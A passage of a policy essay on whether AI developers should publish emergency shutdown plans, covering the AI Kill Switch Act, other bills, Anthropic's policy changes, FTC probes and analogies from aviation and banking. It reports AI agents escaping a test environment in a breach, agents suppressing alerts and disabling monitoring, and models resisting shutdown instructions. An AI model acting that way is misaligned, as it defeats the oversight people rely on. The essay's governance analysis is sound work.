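The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, has more to do with emergencies than any other bill before the US Congress. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It has not become law.

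The sponsors' text would require a large developer to be able to stop its model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. It would not require the developer to write or publish a plan for doing so. The developer would probably write something down anyway, if only to show officials that it had the capability.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring graded measures: slowing the system, disabling some of its capabilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. These resemble the proposals of O'Brien and colleagues, and the bill uses their term, "deployment corrections". Moving customers to a backup is Aldermoor's fifth entry, but the Secretary would not have to require it, and the bill gives customers no right to see the arrangements.

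Developers would report incidents to the Secretary within 15 days. The bill's definition of an incident usefully goes beyond California's by including a model's interference with a lawful instruction to shut it down, even if nobody is hurt. However, it leaves out events that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began in a test, so OpenAI might have argued that the breach was exempt. The government would have had a good case that it wasn't, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs.

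After an incident, the Secretary could order the developer to take proportionate action, including a shutdown. The developer could ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime, and defying the order could cost it up to $20 million a day. The developer would also have to tell users about the order and how it might affect them, as far as practicable, so the public would quickly learn of a large shutdown. The Secretary would have to report the incident and the action ordered to Congress, though not necessarily in public.

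Under the bill, non-public information that developers submitted would be exempt from federal, state and local freedom-of-information laws. The only document it would guarantee the public in advance is a set of voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems, which the government would write and post online. Those standards might help a journalist ask better questions, but would not show whether any company met them.

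Lieu defends the bill by citing 12 June, when a Commerce Department export-control order led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline. Lieu argues that officials had to improvise with a trade rule that gave them no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," Lieu wrote. That is a good argument for companies as well as governments to have a procedure, but it does not settle who should be able to read it beforehand.

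### Other federal proposals

Three broader proposals were pending in Congress in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the original version, introduced in July, included risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* traces the bill to a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. That draft would have required large developers to publish frameworks, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. Representative Lori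 Trahan is now sponsoring a revised FRONTIER Act.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which its three sponsors outlined in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might well come across a contingency plan. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Only the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately.

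Their comparison mentions no duty to publish a contingency plan in any of the three proposals. According to the comparison, none of them would override stronger state laws, so California and New York could go on requiring public frameworks even if Congress passed one. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The White House reviews models under a framework it has not published.

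### China

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, including companies that offer AI services online, to prepare emergency plans for security incidents. When an incident happens, they must carry out the plan and report to the authorities. China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, covers AI security as well as older hazards such as epidemics.

Reporting deadlines are short by Western standards. Under rules that took effect in November 2025, most network operators must report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial internet regulator within four hours. Within 30 days of dealing with the incident, they must also submit an analysis of its causes, the response and the lessons.

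These rules deal mainly with attacks, technical failures and data leaks. They suit the theft of model weights better than a case where a model resists control, which a company might not recognise as a cybersecurity incident. An operator must have a plan and explain itself to officials after an incident, but it has no general duty to show the plan to its customers or the public.

### The rules side by side

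| Jurisdiction | Published | Filed in confidence | Not required |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53, in force) | A framework describing the developer's approach to incidents, with redactions described and justified | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk | The contingency plan; routine filing of the unredacted framework |
| New York (RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027) | A framework describing in detail how the developer handles incidents, with the same rule on redactions | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk; official contacts | The contingency plan, unless the new office makes a rule |
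| European Union (code of practice, for signatories) | A summary of the framework, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | The full framework; model reports; detailed incident reports | Publication of the contingency plan; a public explanation of removals |
| United States (AI Kill Switch Act, not law) | The government's voluntary standards for shutdown | Incident reports | A written contingency plan |
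| China (cybersecurity rules, in force) | No emergency plan | Incident reports; analysis after the incident | Publication of the emergency plan that operators must have |

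## The case for publishing

No law now in force requires AI developers to publish their contingency plans, so advocates of publication still have to persuade either the companies or lawmakers. Their main arguments are that publication would let outsiders hold a company to its plan, make it harder for the company to go back on its promises, and let hospitals, cloud providers and governments fit their own plans to it. They also argue that the people who bear the risk have a claim to know what the company would do. Most advocates of openness have been asking for test results and safety frameworks, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to contingency plans.

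### Accountability

In an emergency, the developer that decides whether to switch off a model also earns money from keeping it running. If its plan were public, outsiders could check whether the company followed it, which would give executives a reason to do so. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes several people who make similar arguments about safety information in general. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wants outsiders to be able to "evaluate whether companies are telling the truth". For the governance researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, transparency "is the key to making AI go well".

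Public promises make this kind of checking possible. Google had told the Biden White House that it would publish reports on all significant new models it released. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about the model's safety tests, critics could point to that promise. Some people replied that the promise did not require the report to come out with the model. Because the wording was so loose, outsiders could criticise Google but could not show that it had broken its promise.

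Collman, Rogero and Brewer made a more thorough check in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the paper in 2025 as its authors' personal view. They went through the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found that none stated how much risk the company considered acceptable. They also inserted words they thought the companies had left out, such as "we believe" where Anthropic had written that a set of safeguards "is appropriate" for its current models.

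Collman and colleagues found that Anthropic had originally promised to "proactively plan for a pause in scaling" and to manage its finances so that it could afford one, but later removed that promise while keeping its commitment to pause. None of the other frameworks mentioned planning for a pause, and a company that doesn't plan for one may be unable to afford it. Readers could see the deletion because Anthropic had published both versions. Collman and colleagues also asked what Google DeepMind would do, and how quickly, if its monitoring raised a warning about a model, but its framework didn't specify.

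The criticism had little visible effect, and Anthropic went on to drop the commitment to pause as well. Critics can't make a company change its plan, though they can embarrass it. Even Collman and colleagues, who are severe critics, would accept companies giving their risk estimates in "closed sessions with auditors and regulators" instead of publishing them, provided that those people had the skill to spot weaknesses and the power to halt dangerous research.

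Outsiders also need to know what the company did. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses it found when it reviewed its own compliance in 2024, including a round of tests finished three days late. Nobody could have learned of that delay by reading the policy. Similarly, if Aldermoor's staff waited an hour before restricting a dangerous model, the public would find out only if someone released the logs.

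A bigger worry is that publication could make the plans worse. California already penalizes companies for breaking a published framework, which gives them a reason to be vague. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds that ambiguity helps companies negotiate with regulators and competitors, and that they resist fixed triggers because these limit managers' discretion. If lawmakers made Aldermoor publish its plan, its lawyers might write one that committed it to nothing. Staff who had to rely on that plan in an emergency would be worse off than with a precise but secret one. If they had a second, more precise plan, outsiders would be checking the company against the wrong document.

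Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that detailed documentation can benefit a developer. They cite research on nuclear security, including work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thorough records of how an operator manages risk can reduce its legal liability and make insurance easier to get. American courts consider what was reasonable as well as what was common. In 1932, a court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. By the same reasoning, one developer's published shutdown plan could make it harder for a rival to defend having none. But a developer could get most of the benefit to itself by showing a detailed plan to insurers and courts, without publishing it.

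### Commitment

A public promise may also change behaviour before anything goes wrong. As the economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a threat or promise works by changing what other people expect, so they have to know about it and believe it. A government's secret resolve to retaliate against an attack deters nobody. Stanley Kubrick, who consulted Schelling, used this point in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks but has not yet announced it.

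Schelling also argued that people can gain by giving up their freedom to back down, as long as others can see that they have done so. Suppose Aldermoor's executives have agreed to shut the model down if it keeps acting after an instruction to stop. When that happens, they will be tempted to wait because every hour offline will cost money. They can drop a secret agreement and few people will know, but if they have published it, customers and regulators may notice, and so will any rival that made a similar promise because Aldermoor had.

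A published promise works only if outsiders can tell when its trigger has occurred and if breaking it would harm the company more than keeping it. Anthropic's experience casts doubt on both conditions.

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with a more flexible system. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, whose crew tied him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

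In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate favoured competitiveness and growth over safety.
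- A single company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. RAND had described one standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

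Schelling described this ambiguity in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A child told not to go in the water will sit on the bank with his feet in, then stand up, then wade a little further, and at no point is it obvious that he has broken the rule. A company whose models gradually approach a threshold is in much the same position, even if its staff are trying to be honest.

Anthropic still promises to publish safety goals and grade its own progress, though it calls these "not hard commitments". It also promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but nobody else can plan around a pause that is left to Anthropic's discretion.

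Publication made the retreat easy to see. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that safety promises from any AI company were worthless, which also damaged trust in companies that had kept theirs.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of taking advantage of a reputation for safety after it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. "Quietly" does not fairly describe the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. It may better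 describe the earlier removal of the promise to plan for a pause.

So publication made retreating harder but did not prevent it. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published bans on military work too, then gradually reversed them between 2024 and 2026. Supporters of publication can rightly reply that a company could have dropped a secret commitment even more easily, without giving reasons to anyone. Anthropic's reasons were also useful because they showed governments which safeguards it thought no company could provide alone.

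Anthropic has since slowed down, although no public commitment required it to. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well it follows human intentions and values). The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors do not seem to have objected to the delay.

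Anthropic's delay weakens the claim that a company will stop only if it has committed to doing so in advance. But a voluntary delay is less useful to outsiders than a promise. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that the company had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security, and that the delay ran from November to January. The public therefore learned of the delay after it had begun. Unless Anthropic defines that standard publicly, outsiders won't be able to tell in January whether the company has met it.

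Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives another reason for openness, one that does not depend on binding promises. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, but engineers would plausibly rather work for a company with a good emergency plan, and they can only compare plans they can read.

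A contingency plan is also less of a burden on a company than the old pause commitment, which could have meant months without a new model while competitors moved ahead. Shutting down a misbehaving model for two days would be expensive, but it would not usually make the company fall behind. Some emergency triggers are also clearer. It may take time to establish whether the weights have left the network, but that is a question of fact, whereas deciding whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is partly a matter of judgement. Developers may therefore keep public promises about emergencies even if they abandon promises that would put them behind their competitors.

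### Coordination

Anthropic has made conditional promises to delay, which can work only if it can find out what its competitors are doing. Emergency planning also requires knowing what others will do, and it involves more organizations. A developer's response depends on the responses of cloud providers, hospitals, power companies and governments, and theirs depend on the developer's.

Companies and researchers have put most of their effort into preventing disasters, and much less into working out how organisations would respond together if prevention failed. Mengesha calls this the "coordination gap". Incentives partly explain it. A developer that pays for spare capacity or slows its work to make society more resilient bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit, so each developer does too little. As a result, people in a crisis would either be having the important conversations for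 the first time or having them without knowing how the others were reasoning.

Suppose Aldermoor plans to move its hospital customers to a rival's model during a shutdown. Two other developers have chosen the same rival as their backup, and the rival plans to serve only its own essential customers in an emergency. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they would leave the hospitals without a model. None of the companies would discover this until they compared plans.

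Mengesha proposes that organisations share their if-then reasoning in advance, including which warnings they would act on and how they would turn a warning into a decision. They would not have to agree on how likely a disaster was. Other fields already have tools for this. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and nuclear authorities use a common scale so that they don't have to argue about what terms mean during an accident.

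In support, Mengesha cites an experiment on climate cooperation that the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published in 2014. They put people in groups of ten and let each person contribute chips to a common pool. If the pool fell short of a threshold, everyone in the group lost money. Some groups knew the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only a range, the widest being 100 to 200. Groups that knew the threshold exactly or within a narrow range often contributed enough, but groups given the widest range almost always fell short.

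A simplified example shows why. Suppose missing the threshold costs each player $15 and each additional chip costs $1. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and has 149, the player who contributes the last chip avoids a $15 loss. But if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the player who contributes the chip, but $1.50 to the whole group.

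Mengesha concludes that uncertainty about how others will respond makes people contribute less, which goes further than the experiment supports. The players lacked a fact about the danger, which they could not have learned by reading one another's plans. They could tell each other beforehand how much they intended to contribute, but the groups that faced the widest range still failed. AI developers face a similar uncertainty about the danger, because nobody knows exactly how capable a model must be before people lose control of it, and they would not find out even if every developer published its contingency plan.

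A 1992 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, which Mengesha also cites, is a better match. Pairs of people played a game in which both did best if they both chose an ambitious option, but either could choose a safer one. When both players could announce their intentions first, they almost always reached the best outcome, even though the announcements weren't binding. They reached it less reliably when only one player could make an announcement. A hospital and a developer are in roughly this situation, because both want the hospital to keep running and each has to guess what the other will do. The result also suggests that it wouldn't be enough for only developers to publish their plans. Hospitals would have to tell Aldermoor how long they need to switch to manual working.

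For this kind of coordination, certain organisations need to read the plan, but the public does not. Mengesha accepts this and would let a public authority keep a registry with restricted access to the detailed plans. Access is harder to restrict when a plan has more readers. Aldermoor could brief a few cloud providers in private, but it could not expect a plan sent to thousands of hospitals and power companies to stay confidential, so it might as well publish the parts they need.

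### Consent and trust

The remaining argument is that developers owe it to the public to disclose their plans. A developer that builds a dangerous model exposes people to a risk they did not choose and mostly cannot avoid. If people put at serious risk by someone else's work have a claim to know how that person would respond if it went wrong, the public has a claim to know what is in the plan. Collman and colleagues make this complaint when they ask how much risk OpenAI is "willing to accept on humanity's behalf".

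Doctors accept a similar duty to tell patients what could go wrong in an operation, even if knowing will worry them. But a patient can refuse the operation, while someone who dislikes Aldermoor's plan cannot opt out of an AI catastrophe. Publication would let that person prepare, complain or vote differently, which is much less than consent. Voters can also agree, through their representatives, to keep some plans secret, as they do with many police and military plans.

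The claim covers only part of the plan. People have a strong interest in knowing what would make Aldermoor act, who would decide, how warnings would reach the public and which services might stop, but they can judge whether the company is treating them fairly without knowing its passwords.

People often make the separate argument that openness would increase public trust in AI companies, but the evidence from other fields is mixed. In 2013, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues published experiments from the Netherlands and South Korea that tested whether transparency increased trust in government. The effect was small and sometimes negative, especially in South Korea.

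Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) found more encouraging results when they tested messages about Covid-19 vaccines on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Messages that openly described a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

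OpenAI's published statement that its teams will "take action to mitigate and contain incidents" is closer to vague reassurance than to an open account of what might go wrong. However, a health authority that speaks openly about a vaccine it recommends is in a different position from a company whose own product is the danger. People might read the same openness from an AI company as an admission of guilt.

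Anyone who argues that the public has a right to know can accept this loss of trust. If Aldermoor's plan didn't provide for hospitals, its readers should trust the company less.

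## The case for secrecy

A company that would lose trust by publishing its plan has a selfish reason to hide it, but there are also respectable reasons. The two best known are that attackers would prepare for the measures in the plan and that the public would panic on reading it. The first justifies hiding only the parts an attacker could use, while the second, if true, could justify hiding the whole plan. A cautious company might prefer secrecy even if it was unsure about both, because it could still publish the plan later, whereas publication can't be undone.

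Governments often start from secrecy in security matters. The White House has not published its framework for reviewing AI models and has classified the review process, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026). Smaller AI companies were unhappy about this, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). A company that hasn't seen the rules will find it hard to prepare for them.

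Four other arguments, which get less attention, concern lawsuits, honest planning, the freedom to improvise, and the risks people take when they expect a rescue.

### Liability

A lawyer might well advise Aldermoor to publish as few numbers as possible. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

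California's penalties for breaking a published framework already give Aldermoor a reason to be vague about its time limits, and the law on deception gives it another. Suppose a hospital chooses Aldermoor because of its published rule that after twenty minutes the decision passes to the senior engineer on shift. One night the engineer is afraid to act alone, and the model runs for an hour. A lawyer suing Aldermoor would cite the rule as a specific safety claim that the hospital relied on.

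One missed deadline would not prove deception. A promise is misleading if the company had no reasonable basis for it when it was made, for instance because the company had never given the engineer the necessary access. But Aldermoor might have to undergo an expensive investigation to establish that it acted in good faith, and its own drill records might show that it had missed the target before.

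A case against the software company SolarWinds shows how much the wording of a company's public statements matters. After Russian hackers compromised the company's software, the Securities and Exchange Commission accused it of misleading investors about its security. In 2024 a federal judge let the commission pursue its claims about a website statement that described the company's password rules and access controls. He dismissed its claims about press releases and blog posts because he thought their general praise of the company's security was too vague for investors to rely on. The commission dropped the rest of the case in 2025.

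The FTC is now collecting the material it would need to compare what AI companies say with what they do. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for marketing materials and for documents about security incidents and safeguards, Curi reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The company has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design, Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Demands like these come before any lawsuit, and the FTC may never bring one.

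In July the FTC proposed using Section 5 against companies that steer their models' answers towards undisclosed goals (Arnold & Porter, *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026). According to National Law Review's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026), a company that describes its system as accurate may lead customers to reasonably expect that it aims for accuracy. The law firm Steptoe, in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, suggested that AI companies check their public statements about accuracy against what their models are designed to do. The proposal concerns accuracy rather than emergencies, but the same reasoning would easily apply to a published time limit.

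On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it had robust monitoring and secure test environments. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

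Bonta also used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. In October, for example, the company had reported that agents working inside it were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Lawyers at other companies may conclude that OpenAI should have kept quiet.

Keeping quiet gives developers less protection than they might hope. In its suit against OpenAI, Florida treats silence as part of the deception. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT while "concealing serious risks" and suppressing internal warnings. The complaint criticises OpenAI for answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. It also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies, so even an unpublished plan can end up as evidence.

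American courts often let juries in negligence cases hear that a company broke its own rules, but they generally don't treat the breach as proof of negligence, partly because that would punish companies for setting themselves high standards. Legislators could give similar protection to a developer that misses a published target in good faith. California's rule on misleading statements about AI risk already has a comparable exception.

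Such protection could be much narrower than what OpenAI has sought. Currier (2026) quotes a Wired report that the company supported an Illinois bill to shield AI labs from liability even when people used their models to kill or seriously injure 100 or more people. The main objection to broad immunity is that the prospect of paying for harm encourages companies to find risks and build protections before anyone gets hurt (Axios *AI+*, 2026).

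Aldermoor could also reduce its risk of liability by calling twenty minutes a target, publishing how often its drills meet it, and correcting the figure when performance slips. Fear of liability is a fair reason to withhold exact time limits or publish them only as targets, but not to hide who decides or whom the company will notify, because Aldermoor can keep that information accurate by updating a web page.

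### Candour

Planners have to admit weaknesses before anyone can fix them. Aldermoor's plan might record that only two engineers know how to carry out a full shutdown, and that the last drill failed because one of them was on holiday. Staff may readily write this for their colleagues, but if they expect journalists and prosecutors to read it, they may write "trained personnel are available" instead. The executive who controls the training budget may then never learn of the problem.

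Anthropic's prospectus, filed before it sold shares in November, gives some idea of how companies write about danger when the law requires them to do so publicly. The State of AI, a commentary site, had argued that a frank account would help "every plaintiff's lawyer, short seller and hostile senator", but that playing down the risks would also be damaging. The prospectus devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). In it, Anthropic admitted that its models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

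That is a serious admission, and Anthropic might not have made it so formally without the disclosure rules. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing played down the danger "quite a lot" and mentioned existential risk only briefly. A company can list dozens of risks without identifying its weakest safeguard.

Aviation provides stronger evidence. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected air traffic controllers from punishment for mistakes they reported, and exempted the reports from freedom-of-information requests. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, writes in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003) that Naviair received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The increase can't be attributed to confidentiality alone, because the law also removed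 the threat of punishment and made it an offence not to report.

The United States found a similar solution. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports in 1976 and has since received more than two million. Its staff remove names and other identifying details, then put many of the accounts in a public database so that others can learn from the mistakes without knowing who made them.

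An accident in 1974 had shown why pilots need to hear about each other's mistakes. A TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

In medicine, keeping reports internal has not been enough to make staff file them. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that hospitals' internal reporting systems captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients, mostly because staff didn't think the other events needed reporting. An AI company whose employees don't recognise a warning sign will have the same problem, whether or not it publishes its plan.

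AI developers can copy only part of aviation's solution. There are so few leading developers that readers might identify a company even if its name were removed. If a report revealed that only two engineers could shut down the company's model, an attacker might exploit that weakness before the company fixed it. Developers therefore have a good case for withholding drill results and lists of known weaknesses, at least for a time. Staff who can't predict which pages the company will publish may tone down all of them. It may therefore be best to keep the whole working document private and write a separate public version, though the company would then need someone to check that the two versions agree.

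An auditor could check a contingency plan without making it public. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI, an organisation led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, supported the law and argues that credible audits depend on secure access to non-public information. Companies could also be candid with one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would organise peer reviews of incidents.

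### Flexibility

Planners can't foresee every emergency, and a rule written for one can do harm in another. Suppose Aldermoor has published a promise to shut its model down if the model keeps acting after an instruction to stop. This happens while the model is helping several hospitals fight off a cyberattack, and engineers trace the problem to a faulty connection that they can repair in minutes. Limiting the model's actions might be safer than shutting it down. But executives who did so would have to explain why they had broken their promise, and they might order the shutdown just to avoid that.

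Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant applied the wrong rule in 1979. A valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing cooling water, but one instrument suggested there was too much. The operators' training had stressed the danger of overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted. The industry then rewrote its emergency procedures so that operators could respond to readings such as temperature and pressure without first working out which kind of accident they faced.

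Three Mile Island shows the danger of badly designed rules, and keeping those rules secret would not have improved them. Publication creates a separate problem by making it harder for staff to depart from a rule, but planners can deal with much of that in advance. In the United States, a pilot may break the general flight rules as far as an emergency requires, and must send the regulator a written report if asked. Aldermoor could publish a similar clause, allowing two senior people to agree to depart from the plan if the company explained their decision within a week. Executives might abuse the clause to keep a profitable model running, but outsiders could challenge their explanation.

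Anthropic's abandoned commitment to pause is the best-known case of an AI company deciding that a published rule was too rigid. The rule seems to have done some good while it lasted. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic says its old policy encouraged it to develop stronger safeguards. In another post with the same title, someone who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies says the commitments never had to be ironclad to create urgency, because companies would be embarrassed to fall short.

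Companies can also revise their rules openly. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised Anthropic for loosening a 2023 promise to define certain warning-sign tests before training more capable models. A spokesperson denied that the company could change its policy "at any time", citing a process that requires board approval. That process would be too slow in an emergency, so a contingency plan needs its own rule for exceptions.

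Flexibility also makes a plan less useful. The highest score in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* was 34% and the median 18%. The assessors complained that vague commitments made it hard to predict what companies would do or tell whether they had kept their word. Employees who have to act on a vague plan face the same difficulty.

The need for flexibility is a reason not to promise one exact response to each trigger, but it doesn't justify hiding the triggers or the name of the decision-maker. When an event surprises the planners, it matters even more that everyone knows who is in charge.

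### Moral hazard

People take more risks when they expect someone else to bear the losses. Economists call this moral hazard, and central banks long treated it as a reason to keep their emergency plans vague.

A central bank can lend to a bank that has run short of cash, so that a panic doesn't destroy a sound business. In *Lombard Street* (1873), the journalist Walter Bagehot urged the Bank of England to make clear in advance that it would lend freely in a panic, at a high rate of interest and against good security. He thought the promise itself would reassure people. Many later central bankers preferred "constructive ambiguity". They acknowledged that they might help a bank in trouble, but would not say which banks or on what terms.

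Suppose, for example, that a risky strategy would earn a bank's owners an extra $10 million but has a one in ten chance of causing a collapse that would cost them $200 million. If they expect no rescue, their expected loss from a collapse is $20 million, so they won't pursue the strategy. If they are certain that a rescue would cover their losses, they will. They break even when they think the chance of a rescue is 50%. If the central bank can keep their estimate below that, it deters them from taking the risk and remains free to rescue the bank if a collapse would be disastrous.

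This works only if the owners are unsure of a rescue. If everyone knows that a bank's failure would wreck the economy, its owners will expect a rescue whatever the central bank says. The economist Xavier Freixas modelled bank rescues in *Optimal Bail Out Policy, Conditionality and Constructive Ambiguity* (1999). In his model, the central bank should rescue some banks and not others, partly at random, but should always rescue a bank whose failure would cost society too much.

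The policy worked badly in 2008. In March, the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase take over the failing investment bank Bear Stearns, which led people to expect more rescues. In September, the authorities let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, and a day later the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. The economist John Taylor argued that this unpredictability had made the panic worse. Officials have said that they lacked the legal power to save Lehman, though some economists dispute this. Either way, ambiguity had not stopped large banks from taking enormous risks, and during the panic it left their creditors unsure whether the banks would be rescued.

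In Britain, emergency support for banks worked better when it was kept secret while under way. In September 2007, customers rushed to withdraw their money from Northern Rock after the BBC reported that it had asked for emergency support. In the autumn of 2008, the Bank of England secretly made loans to RBS and HBOS that peaked at about £62 billion, and disclosed them only in November 2009. An AI developer could similarly publish its general plan but say little about a live operation until it was over.

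In 2013 the Bank of England moved closer to Bagehot's view by publishing clearer and more generous terms for lending to banks. But people don't always believe published limits. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the US authorities protected all its deposits, including those far above the official $250,000 insurance limit. Regulators now rely heavily on other ways to reduce moral hazard, such as making banks raise more money from shareholders, who take the first losses.

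In an AI contingency plan, a developer mainly promises to restrict a model, not to rescue anyone, so the comparison with banking is loose. Hospitals that use Aldermoor's model might neglect their own backups if they knew the company would switch them to an older model. But leaving them unsure would be dangerous, because they wouldn't know what to prepare for. Aldermoor would do better to publish the limits of its help and make that help conditional on the hospitals practising the switch. Moral hazard is therefore a weak reason to hide even the part of the plan that deals with customers.

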